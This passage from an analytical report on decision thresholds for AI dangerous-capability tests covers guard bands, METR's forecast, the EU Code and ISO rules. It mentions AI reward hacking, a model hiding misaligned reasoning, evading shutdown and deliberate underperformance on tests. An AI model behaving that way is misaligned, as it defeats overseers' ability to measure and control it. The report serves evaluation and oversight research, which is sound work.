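OpenAI has since added more checks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI now also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The safety reviews cover a model's behaviour and the safeguards around it as well as its capabilities, so OpenAI can hold back a model because of problems that capability scores don't show.

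### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic took a similar precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. It later found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2. If Anthropic applied the 2025 precaution to both thresholds, doubt alone would be enough to find that the model had reached CB-1, but finding that it had not reached CB-2 would require evidence that it lacks the capability.

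Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold for each of its capability limits. The alert is meant to go off when a model might reach the limit before the next round of tests. This is also guarded acceptance, but the safety buffer is mainly meant to cover progress between tests, so sampling error would need a separate allowance.

### METR's forecast and the 20-hour bound

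METR has combined both allowances in one calculation. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it considered two threats: an AI system that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and one that can get the resources it needs to run independently and evade shutdown. Either could cause harm inside a company before any public release. METR therefore tried to put an upper bound on what OpenAI might develop over the following six months, in four steps:

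1. It drew random samples from its tasks and results, as it does for its uncertainty intervals. Each sample gave an estimate of the model's time horizon and an estimate of how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing.
2. It projected each sample's horizon forward at that sample's growth rate. It started the projection 60 days early, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use before the release.
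3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the value that only 2.5% of them exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes.
4. It compared the result with 20 hours. METR believed that most reasonable ways of extrapolating would stay below 20 hours, and that a model at that level would still be unable to carry out either threat.

This is guarded acceptance with a guard band that covers both noise and future progress. The 97.5th percentile leaves a 2.5% chance of a higher value, about the same as a guard band of two standard uncertainties. The projection was about five times METR's estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes for the current model. Uncertainty about the current horizon accounts for a factor of about 2.2, the ratio of the top of the estimate's interval to the estimate itself. The remaining factor of about 2.3 roughly reflects expected growth and uncertainty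 about its speed.

The rule implies an acceptance limit for the current model. If the projection rises in proportion to the estimate, the highest estimate that would stay within the 20-hour bound is

$$A \approx 20 \times \frac{2.7}{13.4} \approx 4.0 \text{ hours}.$$

The projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below 20 hours, but some of METR's alternative analyses came close to that figure or went over. Counting reward hacks as successes gives a projection of about 19 hours, and also excluding the faulty tasks gives about 26 hours. A projection of 26 hours would have meant that METR could no longer rely on the 20-hour comparison alone. It would not have shown that the model's successors were dangerous, because METR didn't claim that danger begins at 20 hours.

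METR's reasons for considering 20 hours safe are also judgements. A model with that horizon would still fail at least half the time on tasks that take a skilled programmer longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a video game by playing it. METR expected such a model to succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a quarter as long. A tenfold speed-up of research would require nearly full automation, because in at least some areas, checking AI-written code takes people more than a tenth as long as writing it themselves. METR also pointed to its study from early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers gained little or nothing from AI tools even on short tasks, although models at the time had horizons of about an hour.

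The calculation assumes that no sudden breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power breaks the trend. METR stated this assumption and noted that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months. It based several other assumptions on statements from OpenAI that it didn't verify. By May 2026, METR had measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on a larger set of tasks. The forecast covered only OpenAI's models, so this result doesn't refute it. But the result exceeded METR's 13-hour worst case for OpenAI at about the time the forecast covered, which suggests that 13 hours was not an especially cautious upper bound for the industry.

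### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they comply. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how signatories must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable.

Under Measure 4.1, a provider normally defines a series of risk tiers for each type of risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, but they can also include other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The provider must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method works. It must also include a safety margin when it applies its criteria.

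The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take account of three kinds of limitation, change and uncertainty.

| What the margin must take into account | The Code's examples | How it could enter the 20% example |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the risk | The model's capabilities improve after the assessment | An allowance for growth before the next test |
| The assessment itself | Under-elicitation; the past accuracy of similar assessments | A guard band for random error and an allowance for weak elicitation |
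| Safeguards | People or the model get around them or switch them off | No effect on the capability score; the safeguards need their own tests |

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a margin, so simple acceptance doesn't satisfy it. The provider must use a form of guarded acceptance but chooses the tiers and the size of the margin. The measure sets no maximum chance of a false pass and gives no formula for combining the different uncertainties.

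These choices can change the result a great deal. Suppose one provider sets a 20% limit, runs 100 independent trials and allows only for sampling error at the 5% level. A model passes with at most 13 successes. A second provider uses the same limit, number of trials and significance level, but also expects the model's success rate to grow by half before the next test and subtracts 5 percentage points from the limit to allow for weak elicitation. It needs evidence that the current rate is below $(20-5)/1.5 = 10\%$, so a model passes with at most four successes. A model with a true rate of 5%, a quarter of the limit, would fail this stricter test more than half the time. The first provider would struggle to show that it had considered growth and elicitation, but providers with margins between these two could argue that theirs were appropriate.

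Providers apply the margin when deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable, which is a broader question than whether the model exceeds a capability limit. A model can reach a high tier and still be acceptable if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. If the risk is unacceptable, or is likely to become so soon, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to act before going ahead, for example by restricting the release or adding safeguards and then reassessing the risk.

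The Code relies on justification and review to check these choices. Before putting a model on the market, the provider must send the European AI Office a report explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The report must contain all the relevant evaluation results, explain how the provider elicited the model's abilities and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Measure 7.3, which lists these items, doesn't separately require the number of trials or the standard uncertainty, although a description of how the provider ran the tests should include the number of trials.

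Providers must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far, and may give the estimate as a probability distribution. A provider that gave a distribution could calculate its allowance for growth in much the same way as METR does.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the Code, shows how little a provider may publish about its safety margins. OpenAI states that it incorporates appropriate margins but doesn't say how large they are. Its only example is the practice of treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out. The AI Office may receive more detail in the reports on individual models.

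### Missing numbers in public reports

A numerical rule also needs data that developers often leave out. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine documents reported how strongly related trials were correlated. The documents date from 2023 to May 2025, and Kaur looked at rates of harmful behaviour rather than capability scores, so the review may not describe current capability reports. But any guard band based on a success rate needs the same two numbers, because a percentage alone doesn't show how many trials were run.

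Even an exact count can leave the harm rate unclear. Kaur describes a result from the 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Treating each prompt as one trial gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the harm rate. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. That share matters more for a release decision because users receive individual responses.

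### Judgement or a fixed number

Experts using their judgement can respond to evidence that nobody planned for. A rule based only on ExploitBench scores would not have accounted for the previously unknown flaws that Astra discovered, or for OpenAI's suspicion that the model had seen the test material in training. Capability limits such as "meaningful" help for a novice also don't correspond to any single score, so someone has to decide which tests represent them and how much weight to give each one.

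OpenAI's proposal for a shared numerical measure shows how hard it is to find a good one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, OpenAI wants common standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross one of the limits. OpenAI favours basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts how a text continues, together with other evaluations.

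Evaluators can compute perplexity on so much text that the sampling error, and any guard band based on it, almost disappears, but larger doubts would remain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without its perplexity changing. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published values come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

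The main problem with judgement is that nobody can calculate its error rate. The cutoff of 13 successes has a false-pass risk of at most 4.7%, but there is no such figure for a committee that weighs all the available evidence. The committee's record doesn't help much either, because the public learns of a doubtful case when the company treats it as a fail and announces new safeguards, while one that passes may look like any other release. OpenAI's precautionary decisions are evidence of caution, but they don't show how often it decided to pass a model when the evidence was doubtful.

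Relying on judgement also makes it easier to adjust the standard after seeing the results. Kaur recommends that developers publish their decision criteria in advance, along with the harms they will test for, the smallest rate they want to detect and how they will choose the test cases. According to Kaur, developers can calculate before running a test whether it can support a claim of safety. They can do this for sampling error, but the effect of weak elicitation is harder to calculate in advance.

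A policy can use both a numerical test and expert judgement if it lets experts fail a model that passed the test but not pass one that failed it. In the running example, the false-pass risk from sampling error then stays at or below 4.7%, however poor the experts' judgement is. That limit no longer holds if experts can also overrule a fail. Letting experts fail models that passed the test does increase false fails. A safe model with a true rate of 10% passes the numerical test 88% of the time, but its overall pass rate would be 79% if experts wrongly failed a tenth of the safe models that passed the test. Experts who believe that a fail came from a broken test could order a new test under rules fixed beforehand.

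OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the Safety Advisory Group clear a model without further research when the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds. If a score is above its threshold, the group can ask for a deep dive, and the framework doesn't rule out clearing the model afterwards.

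## Should the certifier and the relying party face different thresholds?

The certifier tests a model and states that it is below the capability limit. The relying party accepts that statement and acts on it, for example by allowing a release, buying access to the model or insuring the developer. Both should use the same capability limit, because it defines which models need different treatment. But their acceptance limits can reasonably differ, because they may be trying to prove different things and a mistake may harm one more than the other.

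### Doubt counts against the party that has to prove its claim

Makers and buyers of machined parts have had a standard with separate rules for each side since the 1990s. The first edition of ISO 14253-1, ISO's *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (1998), had one clause for a supplier proving that a part meets its specification and another for a customer proving that it doesn't. The third edition, ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), keeps this division. India has adopted the third edition unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023).

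Under the standard, measurement uncertainty counts against whichever party makes the claim. A supplier can declare that a part conforms only if the part has at least a 95% probability of meeting the specification, and a customer can declare that it doesn't conform only if it has at least a 95% probability of lying beyond one of the limits. The two guard bands usually have the same width, but the supplier's is inside the limit and the customer's is outside it. If a party hires a laboratory, the laboratory's uncertainty counts against that party.

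The 95% figure is a default. The two parties can agree on another probability if they record it in writing, for instance in the contract or the technical drawings. The people a dangerous AI model might harm have no contract with its developer, so a regulator would have to choose the figure for them.

In the running example, a developer therefore needs 13 or fewer successes in 100 trials to prove its claim, and a regulator needs 28 or more to prove the opposite. With 14 to 27 successes, neither can prove its case.

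This rule gives both parties a reason to run more trials. If a model's true rate is 15%, the developer's chance of showing that the rate is below the limit rises from 35% with 100 independent trials to 82% with 400. If the true rate is 25%, the regulator's chance of showing that it is above the limit rises from 28% to 77% with the same increase in trials.

Simple acceptance can have the opposite effect, giving a developer a reason to run fewer trials. A model with a true rate of 22%, slightly over the limit, passes 62% of the time with ten trials, 37% with 100 and 7% with 1,000. Under the ISO rule, a model can't pass with only ten trials.

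The rule's weakness is that it ignores the consequences of each error. Phillips and Krystek (2014) point out in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis* that the balance between the two errors depends on the economics of the product. With a flat prior, requiring 95% proof of conformity treats a false pass as 19 times as bad as a false fail, and requiring 95% proof of nonconformity does the reverse. It would be odd for the same regulator to hold both views about the same model, unless failing the model means something different in the two cases.

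### Who should act when neither side can prove its case?

A model that scores between 14 and 27 stays unreleased if its developer needs a certificate before release, but it can be released if the law allows any model that a regulator hasn't proved to be dangerous. The same standard of proof therefore protects the public in the first legal system and the developer in the second.

For a first release, the developer is the natural party to act because it has the model, usually knows the most about how to get good results from it, and gains from the release. It can run more trials, add safeguards, or treat the model as above the limit. A test of 400 independent trials would shrink the uncertainty zone to between 67 and 93 successes, or roughly 17% to 23%, but the developer would have to plan for the larger test in advance.

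Waiting for the developer to act works less well after a release, because a developer already selling access to a model gains nothing from a test that might take it off the market. The regulator needs some power to act on a doubtful score, even if only to order a larger test at the developer's expense.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text discusses resellers, which are first customers and then suppliers of the same part. If a reseller's measurement falls in the uncertainty zone, the reseller can neither reject the part nor prove to its own customer that the part is sound. The standard suggests that the reseller might pass on the original supplier's results instead of relying on its own.

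Many companies that build products on someone else's AI model are in this position. Suppose a developer has certified a model with a true rate of 15%, and a company that wants to resell it runs its own 100 trials. The result has about a 65% chance of falling in the uncertainty zone. The company could instead pass on the developer's certificate, but this works better for a machined part, which is the same after resale, than for an AI model. The company may have fine-tuned the model or given it new tools, and either could raise its success rate above the one the developer measured. The developer's certificate covers the original model, so the company would have to test its own version.

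### The case for one threshold

A single acceptance limit would be much easier to explain. Every certificate would mean the same thing, and a hospital comparing two models wouldn't need to find out who tested each one and what they were trying to prove. Every score would leave a model either certified or in violation. A developer and a regulator with the same evidence would have to reach the same verdict, so it would be harder for either to choose a rule that suits it.

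Suppose everyone uses an acceptance limit of 13 successes, and a regulator retests each certified model with 100 new trials. A model with a true rate of 10% would lose its certificate 12% of the time, and one with a true rate of 15% would lose it 65% of the time. Both rates are within the capability limit, so these reversals would reflect sampling error more than danger. After a few of them, customers might reasonably stop trusting certificates.

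Moving the common limit to 20 successes would prevent most of these reversals, but it would also bring back the weaknesses of simple acceptance.

A shared rule is still useful for parties that have the same job. Two laboratories that certify models for release should use the same threshold, or developers will take their models to the more lenient laboratory.

### A stricter certifier

If the certifier must meet a stricter limit than later inspectors apply, inspections will seldom overturn certificates by chance. If a certificate requires 13 or fewer successes and a finding of violation requires 28 or more, a model that is truly within the capability limit has at most a 3.4% chance of failing a later inspection. For a model with a true success rate of 15%, the chance is about 0.1%.

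Legal metrology has a similar arrangement for weighing scales. The international recommendation for these instruments, R 76, allows twice as large an error in service as at first verification. A typical shop scale with 5-gram divisions and a 2-kilogram load is allowed an error of up to 2.5 grams when new and 5 grams once in use.

Most of this gap allows for wear, and measurement uncertainty explains only part of it. At the one-third maximum in OIML's verification example, the expanded uncertainty for the shop scale would be about 0.8 grams. A scale that only just passed when new would then be six standard uncertainties inside the limit for scales in service.

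The success rate that people can get from an AI model may rise as they find better tools and prompts, even though its weights don't wear out. A regulator could copy the rule for scales in two ways. It could certify new models against a 20% limit and tolerate up to 40% in service, which would let the success rate double after certification. Or it could keep 20% as the limit in service and require new models to be below 10%, which means four or fewer successes in 100 trials.

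Only the second version protects the public from better elicitation, but it is hard to pass. With 100 trials, a model with a true rate of 5% would get its certificate less than half the time. The rule for scales is easier to accept because a shopper who gets 5 grams too little loses almost nothing, and because inspectors can test a scale against a known weight whenever they like. Evaluators have no such reference for a dangerous capability.

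### A stricter relying party

A relying party may have good reason to want more proof than a certificate gives, for example because it has more to lose. With the flat prior and exact calculation used earlier, a loss ratio of 100 allows up to 10 successes, and a loss ratio of 1,000 allows up to 8. An insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe might insist on a limit of 8, while a company that runs the model in a closed system with its own safeguards might accept 20. The insurer would then reject a model that scored 12, even though the company would use it.

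A relying party can apply its own threshold only if the certificate states the number of successes and trials. If it states only "pass", everyone has to accept the certifier's view of how bad a false pass would be.

The relying party may also distrust the certifier. A developer often chooses and pays for the tests of its own model, so a certifier that wants more work has a reason to please the developer. A relying party that suspects such bias can subtract an allowance from the acceptance limit, as with weak elicitation. If it thinks favourable choices by the certifier may have lowered the score by 3 points, the acceptance limit falls from 13.4% to 10.4%.

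If the certifier's score may be wrong, a stricter cutoff is a crude defence, and a new test is better. The dangerous model described earlier could succeed 25% of the time with the best tools but only 15% with the evaluators' tools. It passes 35% of the time with a cutoff of 13 and 10% of the time with a cutoff of 10. But the stricter cutoff also reduces the pass rate of a properly tested model with a true success rate of 10% from 88% to 58%. A relying party that ran its own test with the best tools could keep the cutoff at 13 and would pass the dangerous model only 0.2% of the time.

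Some relying parties can't protect themselves. A bank can refuse to use a model, but people who might be harmed by someone else's use of it can't prevent that use, so they depend on whatever threshold the regulator applies.

### When doubt favours the tested party

Anti-doping laboratories and European vehicle regulators both use guard bands that make it harder to fail the party under test.

Athletes are allowed small amounts of certain asthma drugs in their urine. For salbutamol, the threshold is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre, and a laboratory may have a standard uncertainty of at most 100. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) adds 1.645 times this maximum to the threshold, which gives 1,164.5. According to the Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine*, WADA then rounds its decision limits up to two significant figures. This gives 1,200, the figure that Cycling Weekly's *WADA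 defends salbutamol rules after criticism over Chris Froome case* reports. An athlete measured at 1,150 is probably over the threshold but faces no charge.

The EU's Euro 6 limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars is 80 milligrams per kilometre, and it applies in full in the laboratory. Road tests use portable equipment, which is less accurate, so the regulations multiply the limit by a "conformity factor" for those tests. The factor was 2.1 for new types of car from 2017, partly to give manufacturers time to adapt, and 1.43 from 2020. An amendment in 2023 reduced it to 1.1.

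| Test | Limit | Decision limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salbutamol in urine | 1,000 ng/ml | 1,200 ng/ml | 1.2 |
| Formoterol in urine | 40 ng/ml | 50 ng/ml | 1.25 |
| Pseudoephedrine in urine | 150 µg/ml | 170 µg/ml | 1.13 |
| Nitrogen oxides from diesel cars, from 2017 | 80 mg/km | 168 mg/km | 2.1 |
| The same test from 2020 | 80 mg/km | 114 mg/km | 1.43 |
| The same test after the 2023 amendment | 80 mg/km | 88 mg/km | 1.1 |
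| AI model, 100 trials, violation at the 5% level | 20% | 28% | 1.4 |

The doping rule makes sense because a false fail can end an athlete's career, while a false pass gives one competitor a small advantage. For a dangerous AI model, a false pass is probably worse than a false fail. A regulator may still owe a developer the benefit of the doubt before fining it, but this is a poor reason to leave the model available in the meantime.

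Anti-doping rules don't always favour the athlete either. Most tests look for substances that have no threshold, and *Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?* objects that a laboratory may report any amount it can detect with reasonable certainty. Some laboratories can detect smaller amounts than others, so whether an athlete tests positive may depend on where the sample goes. LawInSport's *WADA releases four laboratory technical documents for 2022* describes new reporting levels for some of these substances, which should reduce the problem. An AI policy that fails a model whenever anyone gets it to show a dangerous skill would have the same problem, because the verdict would depend on how good the evaluators were. That may be tolerable if the consequence is extra safeguards, but it is harder to defend if the consequence is a fine.

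WADA's guard band also differs from the ISO rule in that it depends on the largest uncertainty any laboratory may have, so a more precise laboratory uses the same decision limit as the others. *Measurement uncertainty in anti-doping quantitative analysis for prohibited threshold substances* (2012) describes harmonised results as an aim of the agency's laboratory rules. Laboratories lose the incentive to reduce their uncertainty below that maximum, but athletes get equal treatment. An AI regulator could do the same by fixing a minimum number of trials and a single cutoff.

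The car rules show how a generous guard band can weaken a limit. At a factor of 2.1, a car could emit more than twice the legal amount on the road and still pass. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors, and in 2018 the EU's General Court agreed that the European Commission had in effect changed the emission limit without the power to do so. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue. The allowance for measurement error could shrink as the equipment improved, and regulators could have defended it more easily if they had kept it separate from the allowance that gave manufacturers more time.

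The limit can be wrong whichever kind of guard band is used. Much of the argument over the cyclist Chris Froome's salbutamol test was about the threshold. Cycling Weekly reported that Ken Fitch, a scientist who had helped to establish the rules, gave evidence for Froome and admitted to a "terrible blunder" in the research behind them. WADA replied that the threshold was correct.

### What a second test adds

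Regulators could require a model to pass two tests, one by the developer and one by somebody else. How much this helps depends on whether the two tests are wrong about the same models.

A model exactly at the capability limit scores 13 or fewer in 4.7% of tests. If the errors in the two tests are independent, it passes both with probability

$$0.047 \times 0.047 \approx 0.002,$$

or 0.2%. If the errors are identical, the second test always agrees with the first, and the model still passes 4.7% of the time. Real tests fall somewhere in between. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores, the figure is about 1.1%.

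The second test also makes false fails more likely for honest developers. A model with a true rate of 10% passes one test 88% of the time and passes both of two independent tests 77% of the time, so its chance of a false fail rises from 12% to 23%.

Two tests with a cutoff of 13 are stricter than a 5% risk requires. Raising both cutoffs to 16 would keep the false-pass risk below 5% if the errors are independent. Pooling the 200 trials into a single result works better still:

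| Rule | True rate 10% | True rate 15% | Exactly 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 13 or fewer | 88% | 35% | 4.7% |
| Two independent tests, 13 or fewer in each | 77% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Two independent tests, 16 or fewer in each | 96% | 45% | 3.7% |
| One pooled result, 30 or fewer in 200 trials | 99% | 55% | about 4% |

If sampling error were the only concern, the two testers should share their data and issue one verdict. The better reason to have a second tester is that it may find capabilities the first one missed. The under-elicited model passes both tests 12% of the time when they use the same weak tools, but it almost never passes a test that uses the best tools.

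A regulator that pays for a second test should ask for different tasks, agent software and people, even if this means fewer trials. It should also keep the two results separate, because the average of a score from weak tools and a score from good ones doesn't measure performance with either.

### Matching the threshold to the action

The second test may not help if the regulator has to prove a violation before it can act. Suppose a developer certifies the under-elicited model, and the regulator then retests it with the best tools but needs 28 successes to act. About 72% of these certificates would remain in place, because a model with a true rate of 25% usually scores below 28.

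Regulators can avoid this by using different thresholds for different actions. Refusing a certificate, ordering more tests and imposing a fine harm a developer to different degrees, so they call for different amounts of proof. The table shows how often a test of 100 trials would lead to each action under one such scheme.

| Action | Successes needed | True rate 10% | True rate 15% | Just above 20% | True rate 25% |
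|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a first certificate | 14 or more | 12% | 65% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Suspend a certificate and order a larger test | 21 or more | 0.1% | 7% | 44% | 85% |
| Find a violation and impose a fine | 28 or more | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 28% |

The middle row matters most for models that are already on the market. It would flag 85% of models with a true rate of 25% and almost none with a true rate of 10%. If thousands of customers depend on a model, suspending it would disrupt their work, so a regulator might prefer to keep it available with extra safeguards until the larger test is finished.

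This scheme keeps most of the ISO rule but adds a temporary step for doubtful scores, in which each side bears part of the burden of waiting. The exact numbers would depend on the loss ratio for each action, and 21 is not a special value.

One objection is that a developer could face three verdicts from one score and not know where it stands. A score of 22, for example, would rule out a new certificate and justify a suspension, but not a fine. Publishing the thresholds in advance would remove most of this uncertainty. Speeding enforcement already works in a similar way, since a driver may be going fast enough for a warning but not for prosecution.

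### Developers, assessors, regulators and customers

The ISO roles fit AI companies fairly well. A developer that claims its model is below a capability limit is in the supplier's position. Under the standard, an outside assessor takes the position of whoever hired it, so its measurement uncertainty counts against the developer if the developer hired it, and against a regulator that hired it to look for violations. A regulator is a relying party when it reads a developer's certificate, but it has to prove its own claim when it seeks a penalty.

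The standard has less to offer when the assessor depends on information that it can't check. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on a list of assurances from OpenAI. Among other things, OpenAI stated that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results;
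- it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound. Before receiving it, METR had already chosen to start its forecast 60 days early. METR later reported that the information supported the bound, but outsiders cannot check this.

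METR published a summary of the assurances, noted that it hadn't independently verified them, and assumed in its risk assessment that they were true. That was transparent, but it means the relying party bears the uncertainty about whether they are true. Under the ISO principle, the developer would bear it, since it benefits from the conclusion that its model is safe.

Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an important assurance is false, and that a dangerous model would then certainly pass. The false-pass risk for a model exactly at the limit rises from 4.7% to

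$$0.95 \times 0.047 + 0.05 \approx 0.095,$$

or 9.5%. Lowering the cutoff from 13 successes to 10 reduces this to only 5.5%, and no number of extra trials can bring it below 5%. The remaining risk falls only if someone checks the assurance, for example by inspecting training records.

METR was also open about its lack of independence. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report for confidential information, not judge its conclusions about risk, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

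METR also had little time. It first got access to an early version on November 4, 2025, received answers to its most critical questions on November 10, and shared a preliminary report with OpenAI on November 14. METR could freely publish the parts of the evaluation that relied only on access that later became public, and other researchers could try to repeat them. The assurances about training and internal use are harder to check from outside, so a regulator with legal powers of access would add the most by verifying those.

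### What the laws require

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the provider complies with the Act when the information it has received isn't enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. Such an evaluation could replace some of the assurances that METR had to accept.

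The Act also requires different amounts of proof for different actions, though it states them in words rather than numbers. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. To impose a fine under Article 101, it must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or through negligence. The Code of Practice calls for signatories to include a safety margin when they decide that a risk is acceptable. This is broadly the order of the three actions in the table above.

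None of these provisions corresponds to a specific probability. A score of 22 in 100 trials might or might not raise a serious and substantiated concern, and a provider could argue that a result well within sampling error of the limit does not substantiate one. The Commission could settle this in advance by publishing how it will treat scores near a limit.

In California, a 2025 version of the bill SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given the developers of certified models some legal protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Each applicant for this role would have had to present a plan for ensuring acceptable mitigation of risk, so much of the choice of threshold would have been left to private organisations.

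Legal protection of this kind makes the certifier's threshold more important. In an ordinary American civil case, the injured person must show that their claim is more likely true than not. On test scores alone and with a flat prior, that corresponds to a score just above the 20% limit. If a certificate makes the case harder to win, the injured person bears some of the uncertainty that the developer would otherwise bear. That is hard to justify if the certifier used simple acceptance, but easier if the developer had to provide strong evidence to get the certificate.

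A 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment would help a relying party find out who had tested a model, but not how strict the test was.

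## How does gaming by developers change the rule?

A developer can try to get a pass without making its model safer. It can repeat the test until the score is low enough, submit whichever version scored lowest, train the model to do badly on tasks the developer expects in the test, or hire an evaluator who will report a lower score. In the running example, a model at the 20% limit should pass at most 4.7% of the time. Each of these tactics raises that chance. A wider guard band can lower it again, but also fails more models that are below the limit.

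### Testing until the model passes

A developer who discards fails and tests again raises the chance of a false pass, as happens when undetermined scores are retested. A model at the limit passes at least one of five independent tests 21% of the time, and at least one of ten 38%. Running ten tests is practical if a computer runs and scores them.

Counting every run removes the advantage. If evaluators plan five tests in advance and pool them into 500 trials, they can pass models with 84 or fewer successes and keep the false-pass risk at about 4%. A model with a true rate of 15% would then pass about 88% of the time, compared with 35% in a single test, so counting every run also helps developers of safe models.

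A regulator that can't see the discarded runs could make the cutoff stricter instead. McCloskey and Michaillat propose this for scientific research in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, where they calculate significance thresholds that allow for researchers searching for a significant result. For a developer expected to make ten attempts, the cutoff in the running example would fall from 13 successes to 9. But if a model's true rate is 10%, a developer that tests it only once would then pass 45% of the time instead of 88%, while one that makes ten attempts would pass more than 99% of the time. The stricter cutoff penalises developers who follow the rules and gives them a reason to break them.

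Drug makers face the same temptation when a batch fails a laboratory test. The US drug regulator's guidance, FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), reports that inspectors have found firms testing repeatedly until they got a pass, then ignoring the earlier fails. It calls this "testing into compliance" and describes it as unscientific and objectionable. The guidance is not binding itself, but it explains how to follow manufacturing rules that are:

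- After a fail, the laboratory looks for a cause. It can invalidate the result if it finds clear evidence of an error, such as a spilled sample, but it has to keep the original data and record an explanation.
- If it finds no error, it can retest under a written procedure that fixes the maximum number of retests in advance. FDA often wants a second analyst to do some of them.
- All the results then count towards the decision. A later pass doesn't cancel an earlier fail that nobody could explain.

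Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *FDA's new guidance for industry* (2007) connects these principles with a 1993 court case, USA v Barr Laboratories.

Most of this would work for AI evaluations, where a crashed server is like a spilled sample. Evaluators could restart the run, as long as they kept the log and recorded the reason. They would also have to look for faults in runs that the model passed, because broken tasks and slow servers can lower a score.

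FDA also warns against averaging a failed result with the retests. In one of its examples, a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the stated amount, and three tests give 80%, 85% and 105%. The average is 90%, which is just acceptable, but the results vary so much that the test may be unreliable. Similarly, two runs of an AI evaluation with 5 and 25 successes in 100 trials each would average 15%, but the gap between them is about four times the standard uncertainty of such a difference, so something probably changed between the runs. Evaluators should find out what changed before they pool the results.

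### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Developers want a high score there and a low one on a dangerous-capability test, but the same statistics apply to both.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, it counted 10 private models from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images.

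To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model without telling the organisers. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated testing more versions, but their figures are inconsistent. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

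Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It objected that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores the researchers chose. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It added that any provider may test private versions, that doing so helps developers find their best model, and that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. Several of the researchers disclose that they had entered their own models on the leaderboard.

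In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that Arena's first public comments did not address the main point, which was that companies could choose their highest score and keep the others unpublished. He wanted the leaderboard to show how many versions a company had tested and what each one scored.

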